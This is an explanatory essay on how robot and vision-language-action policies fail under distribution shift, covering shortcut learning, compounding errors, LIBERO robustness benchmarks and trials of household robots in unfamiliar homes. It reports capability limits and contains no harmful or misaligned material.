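One result of underspecification is shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on tests from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other corners, it did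 no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

Networks trained on photographs take similar shortcuts. Most cows in training pictures stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. A test set with the same mixture of cows and grass can't expose the problem, because a network can pass it by detecting either one.

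Other shortcuts arise because they improve a model's test score. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink carried information that the skin itself might not show, so a model had to use it to get the best test score. Retraining with another random seed would not remove this shortcut. Developers need examples in which ink doesn't indicate cancer.

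Robots can learn shortcuts from the way companies collect demonstrations. If all of the parcel robot's snow recordings came from a fenced yard with no traffic, where it was always correct to keep driving, the rule "if the ground is white, go" would fit all of them. The robot's makers could truthfully say they had trained it for snow, but that training might cause it to drive into the road.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked out how strong such a link becomes. They consider training data made of two batches that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Within each batch, task and viewpoint are independent. Over the whole dataset, the link between task and viewpoint is

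4 / (C + 4)

on a scale from 0 to 1, where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two batches, measured in bits. If each batch has a single task and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each batch, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. With 16 of each it is still a fifth. More variety within the batches weakens the shortcut slowly, and it helps to have the same tasks and viewpoints appear in both.

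Real policies behave as we would expect from this analysis. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. Three other policies, told to put a spoon on a towel, went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of their training data. That data includes more than a million recorded attempts, so its size alone didn't prevent the problem. Such shortcuts may also explain some of the steep drops in performance that testers see when they move a robot's camera.

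### How small errors compound

In the cases so far, the world changed around the robot, but a robot can also cause its own distribution shift. If it drifts 30 centimetres off its line, its camera shows the street from an angle that no demonstrator recorded. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further off its line. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how these errors add up over a task.

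Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of a slip at each step, and an errand takes 500 steps. If the robot never recovers from a slip, every later step fails too. The chance that it has slipped by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and adding this up over the 500 steps gives an average of about 107 failed steps. If the robot recovers at once, the average is 0.5. If each slip causes ten failed steps, the average is about 5.

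Without recovery, 61 percent of errands still contain no slip, and the other 39 percent average about 270 failed steps each. Length also matters more without recovery, because doubling the errand to 1,000 steps raises the average number of failed steps across all errands from 107 to 368.

In general, a policy with error rate ε in the demonstrator's situations can add a penalty of up to T²ε over T steps, if the penalty for each step is at most 1. In the example, T²ε is 250. In some problems the added penalty does grow with the square of T, so no one can improve the bound without further assumptions. If each error adds at most u to the penalty for the rest of the task, and ε is instead measured in the situations the policy itself gets into, the bound becomes uTε, which grows only in proportion to T.

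Snow can make slips more likely and recovery harder. If it raises the chance of a slip to 1 percent per step and the robot can't recover, about 402 of the 500 steps fail on average, compared with 5 if the robot recovers immediately.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method that trains a policy to recover from its mistakes. An expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings. The policy then performs the task, and the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached. The policy trains again on all the data so far, and the process repeats.

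Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With demonstrations alone, the policy did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 one-lap rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off at all. In a second game, policies trained on demonstrations kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a good distance away and never showed what to do right next to one.

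Robot developers still use the idea. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that learned partly from recoveries after failed attempts. The policy folded a towel in 30 percent of trials with the initial amount of recovery data, 60 percent with twice as much, and 70 percent with four times as much.

DAgger deals with the situations that a robot's own errors lead to, but not with outside conditions that were absent from training, such as snow. A robot that practised only in summer learns to get back on its path on dry ground. Unless someone repeats the process in winter, its recoveries may not work when the ground is slippery and its wheels spin.

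### Whether the compounding is as bad as the bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that demonstrations alone can do better than the T² result suggests. It analyzes how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations rather than on the error rate per step. If the robot uses the same rule at every step, longer demonstrations give it more decisions from which to learn that rule, so the error per step falls. With a suitable measure of error during training, the loss then grows only in proportion to T. The main results assume that the program can represent the expert's rule exactly, and the linear result also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

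Their reasoning works best when the policy chooses among separate options, such as the buttons of a game, where it can match the expert exactly. A steering angle can be off by any amount, and a policy almost never reproduces it exactly. For movements like these, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own.

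The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. A policy that imitates well must therefore destabilize one of them, and the demonstrations can't be used to determine which.

The exponential result applies to smooth policies that react only to the current situation, with at most some simple random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can avoid exponential growth in error in a stable system, and so can ordinary imitation if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in every case. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth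 in error with task length when they trained a simulated walker with continuous movements.

One way to reduce compounding errors is action chunking, in which the policy plans several movements at once and carries them out before using a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) traces part of the benefit to the policy acting on earlier observations, which its latest errors haven't yet affected. In the paper's analysis, a policy that plans one movement at a time from slightly old observations reduced compounding just as much. On a road, however, old observations may not show a car that has just turned the corner.

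Some of the guarantees for chunking also assume that the physical system reduces small errors by itself. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this in 12 simulated robot-arm tasks by adding a small error to one movement and tracking its effect. In most cases the measurements could not establish whether the error grew or shrank. In the rest, it often grew and rarely shrank. Giving the policy a new observation after every step seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage, so neither physics nor the policy could be relied on to correct small errors, at least in these tasks.

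### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate how often a robot will meet kinds of situations that are missing from its records. I. J. Good developed the method from an idea of Alan Turing's. According to *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

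Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 crossings, and 400 kinds of situation, such as a snowman on the kerb or a loose horse, occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next crossing involves a new kind of situation is 400/100,000, or 0.4 percent. At 1,000 crossings a day, the fleet should expect about four new kinds a day.

This works because a crossing that is the only one of its kind in the records would have been new to a fleet that had seen all the others. That is true of 400 of the 100,000 crossings, so the next crossing should have about a 0.4% chance of being new.

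For any distribution, the typical error of the estimate shrinks as the number of records grows. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at no more than 0.618/n for n independent observations. With 100,000 crossings, that is a typical error of at most a quarter of a percentage point, which is small compared with a true chance of 5 percent but large compared with one of 0.01 percent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can keep the error small relative to the true chance for every distribution.

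The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the crossings into kinds. If they record the exact position of every pedestrian, each crossing is unique and the estimate is 100 percent. If their only categories are "clear" and "blocked", it is zero. A useful sorting groups crossings where the same action would be right, but engineers may not know which crossings those are until something goes wrong.

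A single example is rarely enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to also count situations that appear in the data too few times to support reliable behaviour. Engineers choose how many examples are enough. The resulting estimate is higher than the ordinary one and probably closer to what a robot's makers need to know.

### Why the first snow is different

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each crossing is drawn at random, independently of the others. That may be roughly true for horses and snowmen, but not for weather, because snow falls on the whole fleet at once and often stays for days.

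At 1,000 crossings a day, a fleet takes 100 days to record 100,000 crossings. If it started on the first of June, its records end in early September and include no snowy crossings. The estimate of four new kinds a day may be accurate for the following week, but on the day of the first snow, all 1,000 crossings will be new in the same way.

The yearly average can hide this. Four new crossings a day for 250 days and 1,000 on a single snowy day both come to 0.4 percent of all crossings over the 250 days. An operator with a few people on call could deal with four stuck robots a day, but 1,000 in one day would overwhelm them.

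The number of crossings is a poor measure of the fleet's experience with weather. Its 100,000 crossings took place over only 100 days, and because each day's weather resembles the previous day's, they provide fewer than 100 independent observations of weather. Experience with snow depends on the number of winters observed, and the fleet has not yet observed one.

### What a clean record proves

A robot that has never failed may have been lucky. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n independent trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n such trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

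A thousand crossings without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. After 100,000 such crossings, the limit falls to about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 crossings a day would still fail about once a month.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that humans drove. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

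The figure applies to a fixed system and a fixed mixture of conditions. If the company changes the software halfway through, the early miles come from a different system. If nearly all the miles were in dry cities, they place almost no limit on how often the cars would fail in snow. The rule also works for snow alone, but then only the snowy miles count.

### Why the size of the drop has to be measured

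Even with a robot's test score and a good description of the first snow, theory can't determine how much worse that robot will perform in it. D'Amour and colleagues give a mathematical example in which such a prediction is impossible. They analyse simple networks that differ only in their random starting weights and have indistinguishable errors on the training distribution. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, roughly triples its error and leaves another nearly unaffected.

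The example rules out any general formula that predicts the new error rate from only the test score and the change in conditions. Two parcel robots of the same model may well lose about the same amount of accuracy in snow, since nobody chooses the weather to harm a particular network. But to find out how much they lose, someone has to run a robot in snow and count its failures.

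## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Researchers run most of these experiments in simulation, with robot arms that carry out household tasks. They take a policy that succeeds on a standard test, change only one factor, such as the position of the camera, and run the test again. Any difference in success rate beyond chance is then due to that factor. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed in more than 90 percent of standard runs but fail in most runs after a single modest change. Which changes lower the success rate most seems to depend largely on what varied in training.

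### Why high scores on LIBERO mislead

In LIBERO, the most widely used of these tests, a simulated arm performs tasks like putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. Studies usually use 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten. One suite has longer tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. Developers fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of the tasks and then typically run it 50 times on each.

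*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks have the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A policy could therefore score well by memorizing one sequence of movements for each task and replaying it.

In one experiment, a team instructed a robot arm to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup, which might have been a reasonable guess since the bottle was gone. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm still reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air.

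Zhou and colleagues also moved objects to new positions where the task was still possible. On the libero-goal suite, OpenVLA (an open-source VLA) and π0 never succeeded. π0.5, a successor to π0 that its developers have also tried in real homes, succeeded in 38 percent of runs. As the team moved an object farther, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 units of length in the simulator, while π0.5 still succeeded in some runs up to about 0.4. The team credits π0.5's larger architecture and more varied training data, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

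Combining familiar skills was hard too. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given one instruction to do both.

### Seven factors, ten policies

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies by changing seven factors, one at a time. The table averages their published results. Four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA, so the averages are weighted towards that design.

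| Factor changed | Average drop in success (percentage points) | Smallest and largest drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 to 65 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose do the most damage. Both alter how the arm has to move for a given picture, whereas changing the tablecloth does not. After the camera moves, a cup in the middle of the image is in a different place relative to the arm than before. If the arm starts from a different pose, a memorized movement ends in the wrong place.

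Changes in layout show the same pattern. For five of the policies, adding distracting objects to the table made little difference, but moving the target object lowered success a lot.

A camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably when the external camera moved. One version of OpenVLA with both cameras lost 37 points, and a version with only the external camera lost 79. Fei and colleagues also replaced the external camera's images with black frames. Three policies that still had their wrist cameras succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs, but with both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. A second camera is good protection against changes that affect only the first, but snow on a street would affect both.

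### Blocked views and late commands

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed the robot's own signals as well as the scene. They applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven policies, including several released in 2026, and ran each policy 13,200 times with disturbances. The policies succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of runs without disturbances and 40 to 63 percent of runs with them.

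Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm. With a patch covering 10 to 40 percent of the image, the policies kept on average only a third of the success rate they had without disturbances. They kept 39 percent when the readings of the gripper's position were wrong, and 48 percent when commands reached the arm one to five steps late. Of the disturbances the team singles out, extra objects on the table did the least harm, and the policies kept 78 percent.

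The policies also kept 70 percent of their success when objects became heavier, lighter, stickier or more slippery. But friction changed by at most a factor of two in these tests, whereas it falls by more than a factor of three between a dry road and fresh snow. A robot arm holding a slippery bowl is also a poor model for a robot whose wheels are slipping.

Policies with similar overall scores often failed for different reasons. Under the strongest motion blur, one version of OpenVLA kept 2 percent of its success rate without disturbances, while another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent. Without any readings from the robot's own joints and gripper, TBD-VLA kept less than 1 percent, while four other policies did about as well as they did with only a tenth of the readings missing. A buyer who knew only the overall scores could easily choose the wrong policy for a particular building.

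The overall scores also depend on the mix of disturbances. Each of the 22 counts equally, and ten of them affect the image, so a robot with clean lenses and a slow network would have quite different odds of success.

### How much the instruction matters

In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instruction lowered success only a little. To test whether this was because the policies understood language well, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. One version of OpenVLA still succeeded about as often as before on the suite of tasks about picking up different objects. Its success rate fell a lot only on the suite of longer tasks.

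The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. The policies had apparently coped with new wording because the wording had little effect on their actions. If a familiar scene always comes with the same task, a policy can learn the task without using the words, which is a form of shortcut learning.

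The text does have some effect. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to an otherwise intact instruction, the success rates of two of their seven policies fell to less than 2 percent of their undisturbed levels, while the other five kept 60 to 73 percent. One of the two worst affected was a version of OpenVLA of the same type that had managed some tasks without any instruction. The words probably influence the movements, but in a way that has little to do with their meaning.

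### Does more data fix it?

If a policy memorizes positions, an obvious remedy is to vary them during training. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tried this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* with a simulated arm and five objects, including an apple, a mug and a Rubik's cube. The instruction named one object to grasp. Agents that knew exactly where every object was generated the demonstrations automatically, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted.

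They trained a small VLA called SmolVLA separately at four levels of variation and tested it at the same level, with 100 runs each.

| Where each object could be | Success | Arm ended within 5 cm of the right object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In its own patch of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 100% |
| In its own patch of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 93% |
| In its own patch of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 100% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm area | 2% | 4% |

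The smallest patches are about as variable as LIBERO. The results in the last row are from 10,000 demonstrations. With 100,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 1 run out of 100. The same increase in data raised the larger π0.5's success rate from 4 to 6 percent.

Unlike the LIBERO tests that moved objects, the last row involved no distribution shift, because the demonstrations had the same random placements as the test. The policy had plenty of relevant examples and still failed to learn the task, although the agents that produced the demonstrations succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. Adding data is therefore not a reliable remedy, even for variation that everyone has foreseen.

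However, the experiment is a weaker test of adding data than it appears. Each demonstration has 50 recorded moments, so 100,000 demonstrations contain 5 million. By default, the team trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 128 moments, or 3.8 million in total. If they kept this setting for the largest dataset, training ended before the policy had gone through all the data once. They also froze the part of π0.5 that processes images, which may have kept the model from learning to locate objects more precisely. Increasing training along with the data might have produced better results.

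More data helped a little when objects stayed in their own patches. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 5,000 raised SmolVLA's success rate in the largest patches from 41 to 48 percent and π0.5's from 10 to 18 percent.

A separate experiment with small patches tested a very simple case of familiar things in a new combination. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training. SmolVLA succeeded in 44 percent of runs when an object was in one of those three regions, but never when it was in one of the other two, even though the policy had seen other objects there.

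### Right intention, failed execution

A success rate can't show whether a robot misunderstood the task or carried it out badly. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded whether a policy's intention was correct, whether it grasped the right object and whether it finished the task, across 50 simulated tasks. They counted the intention as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any moment.

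π0 had the right intention in 85 percent of runs, grasped the object in 54 percent and finished in 30 percent. A version whose only robot training was the dataset used for this test did better, with 90, 67 and 49 percent. Fang and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text gives VLAs a general sense of what to do but not the ability to do it reliably.

I think novelty explains only part of this gap between intention and completion, because π0's gap was nearly as large on the unmodified tasks. On those, it had the right intention in 99 percent of runs and completed 48 percent, a gap of 51 points, compared with 54 points over the whole set.

 

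It is also easy to score well on intention, because many of the scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it. An arm that reaches for something will often reach for the right thing. Intention scores fell too when the robot had a real choice. In tasks that combined an indirect description, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, with a misleading object, such as a toy bunny, π0 approached the right object in only 39 percent of runs.

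How hard an object was to grasp affected success more than whether it was new. Policies generally succeeded more often at grasping a Coke can, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, than a carrot, which was common in it. Success at grasping the same object also varied by up to 40 percent depending on where the arm had to put it afterwards, although the grasp should have been identical.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that policies can grasp well enough but choose the wrong target. Their results support both views. When objects were placed in medium or large patches, the arm nearly always ended up beside the right object but often failed to grasp it, much as Fang and colleagues found. When objects could be anywhere on the table, the arm rarely got near the right one. Choosing the wrong target can't fully explain those failures, because SmolVLA succeeded in only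 15 percent of runs even with a single object on the table. It seems to have had trouble finding any object whose position it couldn't predict.

A robot can fail at more points in a longer task. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split kitchen tasks such as washing lettuce into two or three steps and recorded the first step the robot didn't complete. It paired every altered run with an unaltered one that had the same starting scene and random seed. The policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 74 percent of the unaltered runs.

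Blurring the images lowered the success rate to 55 percent, then 23 percent, then zero as the blur got stronger. At the strongest level, blur turned 59 runs from success to failure. All 59 ended before the robot completed the first step, presumably because it couldn't see well enough to start.

Mild blur and a moderate turn of the camera each lowered performance by 19 points, but 8 of the 22 failures from blur (36 percent) came before the end of the first step, compared with 4 of the 21 from the camera (19 percent). Wang and colleagues present these as equal drops with different causes, although with so few failures the difference could easily be chance.

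The pairing also revealed effects that cancel out. Turning the camera by at most two degrees left the success rate unchanged, but 8 of 80 pairs had different outcomes, with four new failures and four new successes. A policy's success in a given kitchen can therefore depend on tiny details even when its overall success rate stays the same.

These experiments need a policy that works before anything is changed. GR00T N1.5 did only four of 16 candidate tasks well enough to include, and two other policies succeeded too rarely to be tested at all. The measured drops in performance therefore come from the tasks this policy did best.

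### Checking the simulator against a real arm

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, where a policy might fail because the images look artificial or the simulated arm moves differently from a real one. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) built a simulated copy of their laboratory setup and adjusted the simulated arm until it closely followed recorded movements. They then ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, with three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Task progress in simulation correlated strongly with task progress in reality, overall and for each kind of change.

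This is good evidence that a carefully built simulator can stand in for a real robot in tests that move the camera or an object. The evidence comes from one type of robot in one laboratory and doesn't cover changes to the instruction. It also doesn't validate LIBERO, whose graphics Fang and colleagues call simplistic.

In *REALM*'s full simulated test, with 15 kinds of change, unseen objects had the largest effect and moved objects the second largest. Moving the camera came eighth, and on some tasks the policies did better from the new viewpoint. In LIBERO, moving the camera was the most damaging change. This is probably because the policies in *REALM* had trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings with unusually varied camera positions, whereas LIBERO's demonstrations keep the camera fixed. The two tests also measure different things, since *REALM* gives credit for partial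 progress. Still, a ranking of factors probably reflects what the training data left out more than anything permanent about VLAs.

### Cheap repairs

A steep drop need not mean that a policy has learned nothing useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that when the camera moves, a VLA can still choose good movements but receives a distorted account of where things are. To test this, they froze all of π0.5 and added a small correction between the part that processes images and the part that decides what to do:

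F̂ = (1 + γ) × F + β

F is the list of features that describes a patch of the image, γ rescales each feature, and β shifts it. The same correction applies to every patch and every image, so training sets only about 4,000 numbers in a model with billions.

With one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, this correction raised success from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the image-processing part raised success to 90.8 percent, about the same as a conventional method that adjusted 467 million parameters throughout the model. Such a small correction to the policy's view of the scene could hardly have restored its performance if it had lost the ability to choose movements.

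The repair requires someone to demonstrate each task after the camera has moved. LIBERO's objects barely change position, so that demonstration is nearly the same as the test. Li and colleagues didn't test moved objects. They tested lighting, textures and image noise, but π0.5 already succeeded in 93 to 96 percent of those runs, so there was little to repair.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the problem. They altered recordings of robots by changing the viewpoint, background, camera and image quality. One network learned to recognize what stayed the same between versions of a recording, and another learned to recognize the alterations. They then trained a VLA to predict the part of what would happen next that the alterations don't affect, and to base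 its movements on that prediction.

On the visual changes from *LIBERO-Plus*, the new policy's success rate fell by an average of 12.5 points, from 81.6 to 69.1 percent. The best competing policy's fell by 37.6 points, from 95.3 to 57.7 percent. But the competitor did better when only the background changed, succeeding in 93.6 percent of runs compared with the new policy's 70.0 percent. A control with the same design and the same altered images, but without the new training objective, fell from 82.0 to 38.2 percent, so the altered images alone don't explain the improvement.

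### Whether repairs carry over to other changes

Kim and colleagues tested on a real arm whether robustness to some changes in appearance extends to others. They used moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter in front of the camera, none of which they had used to teach the networks what to disregard. Their policy succeeded in 82 percent of these runs, compared with 89 percent without any change, while an ordinary VLA dropped from 84 to 64 percent. The new changes were milder than the ones the method was built for, which had cut the ordinary VLA to 48 percent, but the results are still evidence that the robustness extends to changes not used in training.

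The improvement may not extend very far. Li and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA trained on many camera viewpoints. It succeeded in 88 percent of runs after small camera movements, 66 percent after medium ones and 42 percent after large ones. Both repairs address only appearance. Kim and colleagues list object layouts, starting positions and habits of wording among the shortcuts that their method doesn't cover. These experiments provide no evidence that a robot repaired to handle a moved camera would cope better when a cup is moved, let alone when the floor is slippery.

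### The changes nobody listed

Researchers chose every factor in these experiments, so the results measure robustness to variation they foresaw. The disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* include splashes of water, milk, coffee and juice on the camera, but no snow. Such tests can reveal a policy's weaknesses, but even when a policy passes, researchers still have to judge how likely it is to handle a disturbance that isn't on the list.

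The toy bunny tasks give some idea of what happens when two changes coincide. π0 approached the right object in 83 percent of runs with only distracting objects, and in 90 percent with only an indirect description. With both, it did so in 39 percent, compared with the roughly 75 percent expected if the two effects had multiplied. Fang and colleagues chose some of the distractors to fit the descriptions, so ordinary combinations may be less harmful.

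The number of runs needed to test combinations systematically grows quickly. The 22 disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* form 231 pairs. With three strengths for each disturbance and 200 runs for each setting, testing every pair would take 415,800 runs per policy, about 31 times as many as the original test. Even that would not cover situations such as a snowy street, where more than two things change at once.

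## Trials in homes the robot has never seen

An unfamiliar home differs from a robot's training homes in layout, lighting, furniture and objects all at once. Household robots can now do a few chores in such homes without training on site, but they still fail often. Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested its own robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they completed 56 percent of attempts to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. The robots had learned all three chores elsewhere.

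### How π0.5 learned, and how its makers scored it

An earlier trial used the company Physical Intelligence's π0.5, one of the VLAs from the simulated tests. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used it to control robots with a wheeled base, two arms and four cameras. The model had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes.

Those recordings made up only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of the model's training. The rest came from other sources, including arms fixed in place in many other homes, laboratory robots, and pictures and text from the web. The model also learned to break an instruction like "clean the bedroom" into steps like "pick up the pillow". In the second phase, the team focused on household work and added examples of people talking a robot through a chore.

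The team then took the robots to three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, an object in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. The training data included all of these chores in other homes.

The scoring gave partial credit. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for each of four dishes it picked up and another for each one it placed in the sink. A robot that dropped the last dish on the floor would score seven out of eight, or 88 percent. The team also left out trials that it cancelled because the robot broke down or time ran out. Excluding these is reasonable when comparing two policies, but it makes the scores overstate how well the robot would do in a household.

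On this measure π0.5 did consistently well in all three homes, but the team also lists persistent problems. Some drawers had unfamiliar handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open. Sometimes the robot's arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes the robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

### What more training homes add

To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct samples, so any improvement came from more places rather than more data. They tested these versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms, and average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

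A policy that performs "about as well" as another could still be better or worse. The standard comparison used 40 trials per policy. If scores vary by about 30 percentage points from trial to trial, which is a guess, it could easily miss a gap of 10 points.

The figure of 104 also understates how much variety the model had seen. Even the version with three locations had first trained on data from other robots, including the fixed arms in many homes. When the team removed all the supporting data, even a version trained on the test rooms performed much worse. A few recordings from a customer's kitchen would therefore probably not make up for narrow training.

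Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a related test in which the robot had to pick a named object out of five and put it in a drawer. The objects were of kinds missing from its training, such as a funnel and a pill bottle. The full model succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent without web data and 31 percent without data from fixed arms in other homes. The web data probably helped the robot recognize unfamiliar objects, but the data from other homes made more difference to its success rate.

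Physical Intelligence next tested its models on new tasks as well as in new rooms. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that recombines skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. Its success rate was often above 90 percent on tasks from its training, and between 60 and 80 percent on tasks that were new to the model or to the particular robot. Variety mattered here too, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data harmed performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

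π0.7 still needed help with longer jobs. No robot recording in its training showed anyone loading an air fryer, but it could do this when a person talked it through the steps. Simply asking it to cook a sweet potato would not have worked. The developers could then use the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, after which the robot did about as well without the coach.

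### Thirty rented homes

Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model, and posted four hours of video. The scoring was much stricter than for π0.5. According to 腾讯科技's report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room to pass. It got no credit for partial success, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure.

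Scoring each toy instead of the whole room can greatly change the success rate. Suppose the robot tidied living rooms at its overall success rate of 56 percent, with 14 toys in each room and an equal, independent chance of success on each toy. It would then have handled each toy correctly 96 percent of the time. Figure's percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those for π0.5.

Another Chinese account, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), gives the count as 237 successes in 420 blind-scored trials. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But there were an average of 14 trials per home, and trials in the same home share conditions such as a cramped bedroom. If all the trials in each home had the same result, the margin would be about 18 points. The real margin is somewhere between the two.

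Figure also tested a model with the same design, trained on the same recordings of the three chores but not pretrained on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour. This model succeeded in 9 percent of trials. As 腾讯科技 explains, it started from random parameters, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a ready-made vision-language model. The comparison is strong evidence that pretraining on human behaviour is better than no pretraining, but doesn't show how much better it is than pretraining on web images and text.

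The 9 percent also suggests to a prospective owner that a robot can learn a chore in some homes and still fail at it nearly every time in others.

Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in the 30 new homes with half as much task-specific data. This resembles the π0.5 result, although Helix 02 and Helix 2.5 also differ in other ways.

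The videos show some ability to recover from mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that missed its grasp on the last item in a room and tried again from another angle. It also notes that folding four towels took more than five minutes.

### Epoch AI's warning about transfer

Seven months before Figure's trial, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on robots for the research group Epoch AI. They warned against assuming that a skill transfers to new places or objects unless someone has shown that it does. The table gives their ratings for six chores.

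| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | Evidence of transfer to new homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | A Physical Intelligence model folded 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 did it in new homes, often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Some wiping and putting away in new homes |
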